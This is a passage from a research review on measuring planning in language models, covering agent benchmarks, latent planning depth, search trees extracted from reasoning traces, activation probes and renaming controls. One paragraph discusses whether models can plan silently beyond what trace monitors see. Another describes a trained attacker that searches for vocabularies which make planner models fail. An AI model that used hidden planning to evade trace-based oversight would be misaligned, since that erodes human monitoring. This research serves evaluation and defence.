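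The study also compared writing a complete plan with acting step by step. As an agent, the model could call tools to read the task, inspect the current state and act, and an illegal action ended the attempt. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that acting need not be harder here, because an agent can read the whole task, work out a plan and then carry it out. Yet GPT-4o solved 57.5% of the solvable tasks with a single direct prompt and 40.0% as a basic agent. The other three models also did worse as agents. Across all models, agents inspected the current state before only 7.3% of their actions.

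The shortfall therefore came from how the agents used the model. A success rate without validated actions would not have shown where they went wrong. The models tested were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller versions. The researchers deliberately left out reasoning models, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents.

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on tasks closer to ordinary work. An agent plans a trip of several days or fills a shopping basket, using tools to look up trains, opening hours, prices and coupons. Code then checks the result. There are 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks.

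| Model, with reasoning | Travel: partial score | Travel: fully correct | Shopping: right products | Shopping: fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.8% | 35.0% | 84.8% | 54.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 75.1% | 22.7% | 80.0% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.8% | 0.7% | 78.0% | 45.8% |

Much of the gap between partial and full scores arises because a plan must pass every check to be fully correct, though Zhang and colleagues take the gap as a sign that agents struggle to combine correct steps into a coherent plan. The travel score covers eight aspects of feasibility. GPT-5.2 satisfied 88.5% of these on average and met all of the user's personal requirements in 83.3% of tasks. If these successes were independent and equally likely for each aspect, 31% of the plans would be fully correct (0.885^8 × 0.833), slightly below the observed 35%.

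The analysis of 140 failed attempts by Claude 4.5 Opus is better evidence of a problem with coordination. The most common errors concerned the plan as a whole, such as overlapping activities or a combination of products and coupons that was not the cheapest. However, the two domains are scored differently. In travel, any itinerary that passes the checks counts as correct, although another language model first converts it into a structured form and may introduce errors. In shopping, only the one optimal basket counts, so an agent that stays within the budget but misses a better coupon fails completely.

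## Measuring how many steps ahead a model plans

A model can sometimes produce a valid plan of several hundred actions with almost no foresight, so a plan's length doesn't show how many steps ahead the model looked. With 100 blocks, the simple Blocksworld rule of unstacking everything first can give a plan of nearly 400 actions without any search. An even simpler rule solves the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves the smallest disk on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and in between makes the only legal move that leaves that disk alone. Solving ten disks this way takes 1,023 moves, none of which requires looking ahead.

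A one-word answer can depend on something several steps ahead. In the CogEval maze, the choice between rooms 1 and 2 depends on the money two doors further on.

Planning depth is the number of future steps a system considers when it chooses its next action, whereas plan length is the number of actions in a plan. To measure depth, an experimenter needs a choice whose right answer depends on something a known number of steps away and on nothing nearer. It also matters whether the model writes the steps down in a reasoning trace or plans in its activations without written reasoning, which is called latent planning.

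### Star graphs

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested latent planning with star graphs. A star graph has a central point, the source, and k branches that run outwards from it, each a simple chain of m points. With three branches of three points, and the number 4 for the source, the graph could be:

```
4 - 9 - 2 - 7
4 - 1 - 8 - 3
4 - 6 - 5 - 10
```

The model receives only the nine links in random order (8 3, 4 6, 2 9 and so on), the source, and a target at the end of one branch. It has to output the first point after the source on the path to the target. If the target is 3, the answer is 1.

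The model can't identify the answer from the points near the source, because points 9, 1 and 6 have two links each, the branches are equally long, and the numbers are random. It has to connect 3 to 8, and 8 to 1. Xu and colleagues left out branches of two points because the answer would be linked directly to the target, so a simple lookup would find it.

They count the branch length m as the number of planning steps. This measures how far away the deciding fact is, but not how many operations the model performs. Tracing back from the target to the answer crosses only m − 1 links, and a network could in principle cover eight links in three rounds by joining links in pairs, then joining those pairs, and so on.

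A model that picks a random neighbour of the source is right 1/k of the time, so accuracy has a different meaning for each number of branches. The skill score corrects for this:

Skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Guessing gives 0 and perfect play gives 1. An accuracy of 70% is a skill of 0.40 with two branches but 0.67 with ten.

A model has latent planning capacity at depth m if it beats guessing for at least one of five branch numbers (2, 3, 4, 5 and 10):

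LPC(m) = 1 if max_k [ Skill(k, m) − τ(k, N) ] ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

Here N is the number of test graphs, and τ is a threshold that a guessing model would reach with probability at most 1 in 100,000. With ten branches and 100 graphs, the model needs 26 right answers, whereas guessing would give about 10. A model that meets the criterion shows some sign of planning at that depth but may not succeed reliably.

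Xu and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch and fine-tuned several existing models. They trained each model on graphs of a single depth and gave it feedback only on the final answer. They could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, so they switched off its reasoning and tested it with and without solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Preparation | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters) | Training from scratch | 3 |
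| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B, GPT-4o | Fine-tuning | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three solved examples | 7 |

Graph size does not explain the failures. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o solved graphs with ten branches of three points each (31 points in all) but failed on graphs with two branches of six points each (13 in all).

### Discovering a strategy and executing it

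A model that never learns to solve six-step graphs may still be able to carry out a six-step computation. Language models trained directly on graphs of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Yet models trained on five steps did beat guessing on graphs of up to eight, which is a form of transfer to longer problems. (Xu and colleagues give eight as the limit in their summary. In their detailed results, GPT-4o stays above chance four steps beyond its training depth, which would make nine.)

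The training signal explains this. The models first learn to name any neighbour of the source, which is right 1/k of the time. To improve, a model has to trace the whole route back correctly, because a method that stops one link short earns no reward for the links it got right. Accuracy then either jumps to near-perfect or stays at chance. Xu and colleagues found that the small transformer's failed runs went on to memorise the training graphs.

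Teaching models the intermediate steps removes much of the difficulty. When Xu and colleagues trained language models to write out each point on the path back from the target, the models solved twenty-step graphs, the deepest tested, after about 20 training updates. They then taught the small transformer to write the steps and gradually deleted them from its training answers. It learned to solve six-step graphs without writing the steps, twice the depth it had reached without this help, but only when the graphs had two branches. Xu and colleagues also cite Saparov and colleagues, who got small transformers to search at least 15 steps ahead by mixing shallow and deep problems in training.

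So the ceiling of three to five steps is mainly a limit on what models learn to do when trained with final answers. Their execution is also limited. When the fine-tuned models failed on graphs deeper than those in their training data, many of their wrong answers were points further out on the correct branch. Such points made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors, which suggests that it traced back from the target and stopped too soon.

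The exact depths in the table are less certain than they look. Xu and colleagues tested the Qwen models on 2,048 graphs per configuration but the OpenAI models on only 100, which makes the threshold much harder for the OpenAI models to reach. With ten branches, a model needs about 13% accuracy on 2,048 graphs but 26% on 100. Without examples, GPT-5.4 had skills of 0.10, 0.20, 0.23, 0.23 and 0.17 at depth six for the five branch numbers. None reached its threshold, so the model's official depth is five. Together, however, these scores amount to about 207 right answers out of 500, which is about seven standard deviations above the 138 or so expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 therefore almost certainly does plan six steps ahead on some of these graphs. A criterion that pooled the results across branch numbers would have detected this.

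The fine-tuning results are also irregular. At depth five, GPT-4o mastered graphs with two, three, five and ten branches but not four, while Qwen3-32B mastered only those with four and five. A fixed limit on depth is unlikely to produce this pattern. Random variation in training probably contributes, but only repeated training runs could show how much. GPT-4o was also fine-tuned on just 100 graphs, compared with 2,000 or 10,000 for the Qwen models, and Xu and colleagues accept that more data might increase the maximum depth it can master.

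GPT-5.4 had one small advantage over the fine-tuned models because it wrote an opening tag before its answer, which gave it a few tokens of extra computation.

Xu and colleagues see the results as good news for people who monitor AI systems by reading their reasoning traces, because models that can't plan far ahead silently have to write their plans down. This reasoning seems right for strategies that a model must discover from final answers alone. The results are less reassuring about models in general, because the same experiments show that a different training method can teach deeper silent planning.

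### Search trees in reasoning traces

When a model writes out its reasoning, an experimenter can try to estimate from the text how many steps ahead it plans. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for four-in-a-row in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game is less common online than chess, so models are less likely to have memorised good moves.

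Each pair among 27 models played four games, for a total of 1,404. The companies provide only summaries for 13 of the models, so the analysis covers 9,696 reasoning traces from the other 14. GPT-5 converted each trace into a search tree. The first level contains the moves the model considered for itself, the second contains the opponent's replies to each of them, and so on. If a model writes that (2,4) looks good but the opponent could answer at (1,3), the tree has a branch of depth 2.

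GPT-5's conversion of traces into trees appears reliable. A person transcribed 140 traces by hand, and GPT-5's trees had the same maximum depth as the handmade ones in 98.6% of cases and matched them exactly in 75%. When the trees differed, it was typically by a single move.

Chen and colleagues measured depth as the deepest level a tree reached and breadth as the number of first moves it contained. Average depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 across models, with a mean of 1.78. Models with larger trees won more often. In a regression with both measures, breadth predicted the win rate (coefficient 0.075, p = 0.0025) and depth did not (−0.015, p = 0.82).

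With only 14 models, that second result is weak evidence that deeper search doesn't help. Its p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.16 to +0.13, so depth could still have a considerable benefit or harm. Breadth is the better predictor in these data, but depth and breadth rose together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

### Which positions influence the move?

A model may write down a long line of play and then choose a move without using it. To test for this, Chen and colleagues compared several rules for choosing a move from a search tree. All of them use a function h(s) that estimates how good a board position s is for the model. The function counts patterns such as two or three pieces in a line, weights each type, and subtracts the opponent's total from the model's.

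Under the minimax rule, each player makes the best move available:

V(s) = h(s) if the tree stops at s

V(s) = max V(s′) if the model is to move

V(s) = min V(s′) if the opponent is to move

where s′ runs over the positions that follow s in the tree. The myopic rule looks only at the position straight after the model's own move, so V(s) = h(s). The discounted rule mixes the two:

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ × (max or min of V(s′))

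Setting γ = 0 gives the myopic rule, and setting γ = 1 gives minimax. In every case, the probability of a move is exp(V) divided by the sum of exp(V) over the candidate moves.

In an invented example, move A leads to a position worth 3, but the opponent has a reply that makes it worth −4. Move B leads to a position worth 2, and the opponent's best reply makes it worth 1.

| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Likelier move |
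|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic (γ = 0) | 3 | 2 | A |
| Discounted, γ = 0.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 | A |
| Discounted, γ = 0.44 | −0.08 | 1.56 | B |
| Minimax (γ = 1) | −4 | 1 | B |

Chen and colleagues fitted the rules to the moves of 13 models, after dropping one with too few usable trees. The myopic rule predicted the moves better than minimax for every model. On turns where only one of the two rules predicted the move correctly, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and minimax 512 times. The best value of γ was close to zero for every model.

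The last result depends partly on the choice of h. When Chen and colleagues replaced h with a more general function, γ stayed at zero for ten models but rose to 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for the other three. In the example above, any γ over 0.17 is enough to reject move A. The myopic rule still beat minimax for all 13 models, but it is too strong to say that those three ignore deeper positions entirely.

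Minimax may also have been at a disadvantage because people and models write about some moves in more detail than others. Suppose a model's written reasoning covers its favourite move closely, including the opponent's most dangerous reply, but mentions another move without any reply. Minimax lowers the score of the favourite because of that reply and leaves the other move's score unchanged. It would then predict the wrong move even if the model had weighed the danger properly and decided that it could block it.

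Chen and colleagues checked that their fitting procedure can distinguish the two rules by simulating choices from each. For 12 of the 13 models, the procedure identified the right rule whichever one had generated the choices. This shows that the procedure works if the models follow one of the two rules, but they may follow neither.

### Deleting parts of the trace

An experiment on three of the models gives more direct evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph of a model's trace with the move it discussed and how far ahead the model was looking. Chen and colleagues then deleted some paragraphs, gave the shortened trace back to the model as its own reasoning, and had it choose again straight away. They always deleted the paragraphs containing the final decision so the model couldn't copy the answer.

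| Also deleted from the trace | Turns on which the move changed, by model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| Everything about the most discussed other move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Text about the chosen move, except paragraphs that mention only first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, but with paragraphs on the opponent's replies restored | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

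The reasoning trace affects the model's choice, because deleting the discussion of the chosen move often led the model to choose a different one. Restoring the paragraphs that evaluated the move shallowly almost always brought the original choice back, and also restoring the paragraphs about the opponent's replies made little difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that the shallow evaluation drives the decision.

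Another explanation is that a paragraph mentioning only the first move may contain a verdict the model reached by working through several replies, such as that (2,4) is the strongest option. Deleting the replies afterwards leaves the verdict in place. The experiment therefore shows that the final choice can be read from the shallow paragraphs, but not that the model wrote those paragraphs without using the deeper ones. A stronger test would delete the deep analysis as soon as the model writes it, then let the model continue reasoning.

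A written plan is better evidence of how a model decides when the task is too hard to do without writing one. On star graphs, a model that writes its way back through twenty points needs each point to find the next, because it can't do the whole task silently. In four-in-a-row, a model can often find a reasonable move from a quick look at the board, so it may not need the long analysis it writes. When the whole discussion of the chosen move was deleted, the three models still picked the same move on 40% to 68% of turns.

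### The comparison with people

Chen and colleagues report that models search less deeply than people, who look four to six moves ahead in the same game. The human figure comes from van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*. They inferred players' search trees from their moves because the trees can't be observed directly.

The researchers wrote a program that plays four-in-a-row in a humanlike way. It scores positions by their patterns, as h(s) does, and builds a tree by repeatedly extending the line of play that currently looks best. It discards moves that look much worse than the best one, sometimes overlooks a pattern, and stops searching at random. For each player, the researchers adjusted the program's ten parameters to predict that player's moves as well as possible. They measured planning depth as the length of the best line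 of play in the program's trees.

The program predicted about 41% of the moves it had not been fitted to, far above chance. The positions it searched also matched where players looked on the board, and the size of its trees helped predict how long players took to move. In a study of 30 people over five sessions, estimated depth rose by about a quarter of a step per session as they improved. It also rose when players had more time per move. The measure therefore probably tracks something real about how much people plan.

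The data give much less support to the absolute number of steps. Van Opheusden and colleagues point out that four to six steps is more than players report or some earlier studies found. One reason is that their program often keeps searching after its decision has settled. Adding a rule that stops the search once the decision is unlikely to change lowers the estimates. The players' moves don't determine the right threshold for that rule, so the data can't establish a single depth.

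In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a different program and reached a very different figure. They studied more than 1,000 people and 121 board games, nearly all of them new to the participants. In one experiment, 238 people judged how fair a game would be before playing it. A program that looks one step ahead explained 81% of the variation in their judgments, while one that looks about five steps ahead explained 65%. The one-step program also generally captured the moves people made when they first played. People new to a game may be a fairer comparison for a language model than practised players, and by this estimate the models' average of 1.78 is not shallow.

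The two depths also measure different things. The human number is the depth a program needs to imitate a player's choices, while the model number is the depth of the planning the model writes out. This text can overstate the planning behind a move if the model ignores part of what it wrote, or understate it if the model works out a reply in its activations and writes only that a move "looks safe". GPT-5.4 looked seven steps ahead on star graphs without writing anything, but nobody has shown that models do this in this game.

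A similar problem affects the comparison of rules. A program with tree search predicted people's moves better than a myopic one, while a myopic rule better predicted models' moves. But van Opheusden and colleagues could use whatever tree best fitted the moves, whereas Chen and colleagues had to use the tree in the text, so tree search had a better chance of succeeding in the human study.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods differ. Researchers could use the same method for people and language models by fitting the 2023 program to the models' moves and ignoring their traces. This would also let them include the 13 models whose full traces are not public. Alternatively, they could have people think aloud while they play and extract trees from their words, but earlier chess research gives reason for caution about this approach. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying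 human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes how Adriaan de Groot asked chess players in the 1940s to narrate their thoughts as they chose a move. The narrations showed no difference between stronger and weaker players, though some later studies using other methods found that experts search more deeply.

There is solid evidence that these 14 models, which date from 2025 or earlier, wrote shallow trees, but not yet that they plan less deeply than people.

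### Reading plans from activations

A model's text may be an incomplete record of its planning, so researchers also look inside the model. They use probes, which are small programs trained to predict something, such as a word the model will write later, from the model's activations. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes on two models as they reasoned through 12 kinds of task. The models were Qwen3-32B and a smaller one that the researchers had trained on the same tasks. The researchers tested whether the probes could predict the next eight tokens, the final answer and the total length of the reasoning trace.

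In the parity task, the model must determine whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The prompt determines the answer, so a model could in principle compute it before writing anything, but the probes found no sign of this. While the smaller model counted through the sequence, the probe gave the right answer a probability of about 0.5, which rose to 0.97 at the last digit. For Qwen3-32B, the probability rose in the same way, to 0.94. Except on tasks whose traces follow a regular pattern, the probe's five best guesses for the smaller model included the actual token more than half the time only for the next two tokens.

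On questions about common sense or general knowledge, probes could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the trace. These predictions were less accurate than the model's answers when it had to respond without reasoning, so Xu, Yu and colleagues regard them as a rough first impression rather than the result of a plan.

A probe can accurately predict the length of a model's trace even if the model hasn't planned ahead. In the parity task, probes on the smaller model predicted the length well, but the trace lists the digits one by one, so its length follows from the length of the prompt, which the model has already read. In another task, the model had to say whether two points lie on the same loop. The length of that trace depends on the distance between the points, and the probes predicted the length poorly.

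Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give a simpler example. If a model only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of its future tokens, but writing that sequence takes no planning. The model may also never use the information the probe finds, as with the linguistic tests that read activations.

A useful control is to train a second predictor on the text alone, as the registered protocol *Before the Choice* did. If this predictor does as well as the probe, the activations have added nothing to the prediction. But the control doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because the activations may hold it in a form the probe can't decode.

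### Changing a planned word

To find out whether a model uses information about future words, a researcher has to change the model's activations. Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning in terms of such causal effects. The model must have an internal representation of a future word or idea that causes it to write that word later (forward planning), and the same representation must cause it to write earlier text that prepares for the word (backward planning).

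The shortest example of planning ahead is the choice between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that plans to write "accountant" should first write "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All of them were usually right when the correct article was "a", the more common one. Only the largest was right on more than 80% of the cases that needed "an", and the two smallest always wrote "a".

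To find the cause, the researchers used transcoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activations down into features, each ideally standing for one concept. When the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an", a feature for accounting was already active. Setting such features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". Multiplying them by five on the examples the models had got wrong made "an" much more likely, while boosting random features did not help.

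A feature for "accountant" might favour the token "an" directly, without any mechanism for choosing an article. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding all the others fixed. Holding the others fixed made the effect much weaker, so most of it passes through those features, including some that represent the articles. This is good evidence of planning, but the planned word is only two words away.

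They used rhyme to study longer plans. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The model had a representation of "rabbit" before it wrote the second line, and changing that representation altered both the line's last word and the words leading up to it. This result satisfies both conditions over a whole line of verse.

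The Qwen3 models met only the first condition, forward planning. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal success rate of about 60% for the largest model. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word of the second line and had the model complete it again while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often whether the rest of the line came from the altered run or the original one, so the altered line had evidently not prepared for the new rhyme any better. The models carried the rhyme sound forward but mostly used it only at the end of the line.

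These models are small by current standards, and planning became more common with size. The result for Claude 3.5 Haiku also shows that the limit does not apply to all models. The distances cannot be compared directly with those in the star graphs, because a rhyme ten words away is one distant goal, and the words in between need not form a chain of dependent steps. Experimenters should therefore state whether they measure depth in tokens, actions or dependent steps.

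### How shallow planning can produce long plans

Models can still write valid plans of more than 1,000 steps when a simple rule is enough, as frontier models did for the lift domain. In such cases, the model only has to apply the rule and keep track of the current state.

Where no such rule exists, a model that can plan only a few steps silently can plan further by writing its steps out. On star graphs, a model that fails at six silent steps can solve twenty when it writes each point before looking for the next, because each written point leaves a problem that needs few silent steps. A planning model can likewise write down the state after each action, follow one sequence of actions until it fails, then go back and try another. The depth of this written search depends on the token limit and on how often the model makes mistakes.

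An experimenter can separate these abilities by varying plan length and planning depth independently. Suppose two corridors of d rooms leave a lobby. One is a dead end, and the other leads to a passage of L rooms that ends at the exit. The prompt lists the doors in random order, so the model can't tell the corridors apart by their description. It can make the first choice by looking just over d rooms ahead, and after that it only has to keep going. If performance falls as L grows while d stays the same, the model has trouble carrying out long plans. If performance falls as d grows while d + L stays the same, the model has trouble looking far ahead. Asking for only the first move, with reasoning switched off, would measure how far ahead the model can look without writing out its reasoning.

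## Controls that change a problem's surface and keep its structure

Most planning problems contain words that hint at the solution, unlike the star graphs in the previous section, which use random numbers as names. Someone who has never seen the rules of Blocksworld can guess that "pick-up a" comes before "stack a b", and a language model is trained on many sentences about picking things up. A model that follows such cues might write valid plans without keeping track of the blocks.

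An adversarial control tests whether a shortcut, rather than the ability being studied, produced a score. The experimenter identifies a shortcut that could have produced the score, then builds a condition in which the shortcut fails but the ability would still succeed. Swapping the doors in the CogEval maze was one example. A good score doesn't rule out the shortcut if it still works in the new condition, and a bad score may come from lacking some further skill that the new condition requires.

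The altered number puzzles in *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) require a model to decode the numbers before it can look for the pattern. One version replaces each number in a series with the name of a planet, then replaces the name with the sum of its letters' character codes, so "Mars" appears as 403. The hardest version replaces each number with a 32-character hash. The original pattern is still there, but a model that is good at finding patterns may fail because it can't decode the numbers.

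### Renaming a blocks problem

Obfuscation is a cleaner control. It replaces the meaningful names in a problem with arbitrary ones and leaves the structure unchanged. In the earlier three-block problem, suppose "pick-up", "put-down", "stack" and "unstack" become "dax", "fep", "wug" and "blick". The facts get new names too, so the rule for picking up a block now reads "dax x requires zop x, tiv x and gorp". The shortest plan changes only in its words:

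| Original plan | Renamed plan |
|---|---|
| unstack c a | blick c a |
| put-down c | fep c |
| pick-up b | dax b |
| stack b c | wug b c |
| pick-up a | dax a |
| stack a b | wug a b |

Let f be the function that replaces the names, and suppose it is one-to-one, so that no two names get the same replacement. An action's preconditions are then in state s exactly when the renamed preconditions are in f(s), and

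f( (s \ del) ∪ add ) = ( f(s) \ f(del) ) ∪ f(add)

The two problems start in matching states, and this equation keeps them matched after every action. A plan is therefore valid in the original problem exactly when its renamed version is valid in the new one, and the shortest plans for the two problems have the same length.

Renaming changes the problem's structure if two predicates get the same new name. For example, if "clear" and "on-table" both became "zop", then "zop a" would be true at the start because block a is on the table, and the arm could legally pick up a from underneath block c.

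### Renaming by degrees

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times. Each time, they replaced more of the action names and predicates (names of facts, such as "clear") with meaningless tokens. A program then executed the model's plans.

| Names replaced | Valid plans | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
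| 0% | 67.5% | 52.0% to 79.9% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 47.0% to 75.8% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 32.9% to 62.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 24.2% to 53.0% |
| 100% | 40.0% | 26.3% to 55.4% |

The shortest plans are the same length in every row, so harder problems can't explain the decline. The model never refused to answer, and Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole decline to malformed and illegal actions.

The first and last intervals overlap slightly, but they are calculated as if the rows were separate samples, when both cover the same 40 problems. The model solved 11 fewer problems after full renaming (16, down from 27). By the exact McNemar test, this drop is significant if no more than 25 of the 40 problems changed result in either direction. About 21 would have changed if results in the two conditions were independent, and normally a model that solves a problem in one condition is more likely to solve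 it in the other, which lowers the number. The drop is therefore probably real, though 40 problems are too few to establish its size.

An unpaired comparison would have been misleading. On two separately generated sets of 40 problems, the same model solved 30.0% of the ordinary ones and 35.0% of the disguised ones. Because one set may have been easier, these scores don't show that renaming does no harm.

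To compare different problems, an experimenter needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on names. Debnath and colleagues used the length of the shortest plan, which they found by exhaustive search. This is slow for large problems, so they also looked for an estimate that doesn't require solving the problem. The best was a classical heuristic that assumes actions never make a true fact false.

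In the three-block problem, the arm can then pick up b and unstack c in the same round, because holding one block no longer stops it from taking another. In round 2 it can stack b on c and pick up a, and in round 3 it can stack a on b. The heuristic adds up the rounds in which the goal facts first appear, which gives 2 + 3 = 5. The shortest real plan has 6 actions, because the arm also has to put c down.

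Across three domains, the heuristic's estimate had an average rank correlation of 0.931 with the length of the shortest plan, where 1 means both put the problems in the same order. Counting the facts in the goal gave 0.802. These figures cover only problems the search could solve, none of which needed more than 12 actions. The renaming result doesn't depend on the heuristic, since renaming keeps the shortest plan the same by construction. The heuristic is more useful for checking that two sets of different problems are about equally hard.

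Debnath and colleagues open with the claim that frontier models solve fewer than 3% of standard planning problems, but that figure is out of date. Qwen 2.5-72B is also a poor guide to current models. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance dropped very little when Corrêa and colleagues disguised the names in the planning problems.

### Random names and the worst names

A model that copes with random names may still fail with names that someone has chosen to confuse it. Let S(v) be the model's success rate when the problems use vocabulary v. Random renaming estimates the average case, and a search for harmful names tries to find the worst case:

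average case = E_v[ S(v) ]

worst case = min_v S(v)

A classical planner's average and worst-case accuracy across vocabularies are equal, but a language model's can differ widely. If a model solved 80% of problems with each of 99 vocabularies and none with the hundredth, its average would be 79.2% and its worst case 0%.

Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to find names that make DeepSeek-V3.2 fail at planning problems. The small model proposed several vocabularies at a time, and a program inserted each one into a problem for DeepSeek to solve. Obadinma and Zhu rewarded the small model whenever DeepSeek failed, added a bonus for names far in meaning from the originals, and penalized duplicates. They then tested its vocabularies on other models, using a solver to check that every renamed problem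 still had a solution.

The table shows how often two models succeeded with a single prompt. In Unlock, an agent fetches a key and opens a door. In Go To Object, it walks to a particular object in a small grid.

| Task and model | Original names | Random words | Searched names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock, DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Unlock, o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| Go To Object, DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 94% | 29% |
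| Go To Object, o4-mini | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| Blocksworld, o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 40% |

Obadinma and Zhu report drops of over 70%, and both models lost that much on Unlock. The result is less general than that figure suggests, because in Blocksworld random words caused nearly all of o4-mini's drop and the search added only 4 points. Feedback also helped DeepSeek-R1, which solved 92% of the Go To Object problems with searched names when it chose one action at a time and was told its new position after each.

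Selection can exaggerate a worst case, as in the earlier example of 24 specifications. This matters less here because the search learned from one model's failures and the researchers tested the names on other models. The figures are also averages over many vocabularies from the trained attacker, so the worst vocabulary must be at least as bad as the average.

Average performance across vocabularies is the right measure for a claim that a model handles unfamiliar names. Worst-case performance matters if the claim is that the model plans correctly whatever the names are, or if an attacker could change the names. A single vocabulary on which the model fails refutes the claim about all names but reveals little about ordinary use.

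A search may also find names that are hard to tell apart. One vocabulary included "improvisationalflamingobaker" and "improvisationalfurnacehypnoticsuggests". In Go To Object, the searched names averaged 14.5 characters, compared with 9.5 for random words. Length alone probably doesn't explain the failures, because the vocabularies DeepSeek-R1 failed on had shorter names (11.3 characters) than those it handled (15.8). Similarity between names might explain them. Another language model extracted the actions from each answer, and it could also have miscopied similar names. A fairer search would fix the length of the names and require them to differ clearly.

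### Controls for other shortcuts

Renaming controls only for the meanings of words. An experimenter can test whether a model needs the whole problem by removing a part that the ability requires and checking whether the score falls to chance. *ICLWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must follow a rule that a user has shown them, passes this test. Without the rule, agents succeeded on only 2.7% to 8.1% of the computer tasks and none of the robot tasks.

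Language models can answer some multiple-choice questions from the options alone. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) showed 12 models the answer options without the questions. All of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a school science test on which guessing gives about 25%.

Some of this success came from shallow cues. One question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw only the options and picked the engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model could no longer find the answer from the options alone.

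In other cases, the models worked out the missing question from the options and answered it, which takes real knowledge. When a model tried this on ARC, its guess matched the actual question in 83% of the successes and 9% of the failures. A high score from partial input is therefore a reason to inspect the items, but it doesn't prove they are faulty. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed questions, automates the inspection by having models guess the question and another model judge whether the guess is right.

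Another control adds irrelevant facts. *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026) reviews early studies, which found that an irrelevant sentence could substantially lower scores on grade-school math problems. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, put irrelevant remarks into partly written solutions to such problems and had 13 models finish them. Accuracy fell by only 0 to 6%.

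This probably makes the models look too robust. In the paper's example, the right answer is 19, and the added remarks give 19 as both Rachel's age and her favourite number. In a maze, the experimenter could add a dead-end room and recompute the best route to confirm that it hasn't changed.

Changing the order of the options in a multiple-choice question can reveal a model's preference for one position. A model that always picks the first of k options scores 1/k on average over all the orders, but zero if it must be right in every order to get credit. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal cite a study in which all the reasoning models tested were still susceptible to such biases. In a planning problem, the experimenter can shuffle the facts, actions and goals, since their order does not affect which plans are valid.

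Unsolvable versions of a problem can show whether a model writes a plausible plan even when no valid plan exists. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues created them with small edits, such as asking for a tower of blocks that closes into a circle. When the models had to write a complete plan, they recognised an impossible task 22 times, but 13 of those involved the same task, in which a robot had no usable gripper. A test with only a few impossible problems could therefore give a very misleading detection rate. Tests should also include the solvable version of each problem, because otherwise a model that called everything impossible would get a perfect score.

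The last control uses pairs of matched items in which a change flips the correct answer, like the mazes before and after the doors change. A model that ignores the change gives the same answer to both items, so it gets one right and one wrong. It scores 50% if items are scored separately, but zero if a pair counts only when both answers are right. Random guessing between two options gets 25% of pairs right. Altered false-belief stories work the same way.

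*ICLWorld* extends the idea to three versions of each rule. No model solved more than 11.8% of the robot tasks under all three. Part of the drop from single-version scores comes from having to succeed three times. The versions also differed in how far each rule departed from an agent's default behavior, so testing only one version could make an agent look more reliable than it is.

### Does renaming test planning or reading?

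The main objection to obfuscation is that it also makes a problem harder to read. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues replaced object names with random strings but kept action names, because they thought hiding the action names would test symbol manipulation rather than planning in ordinary language.

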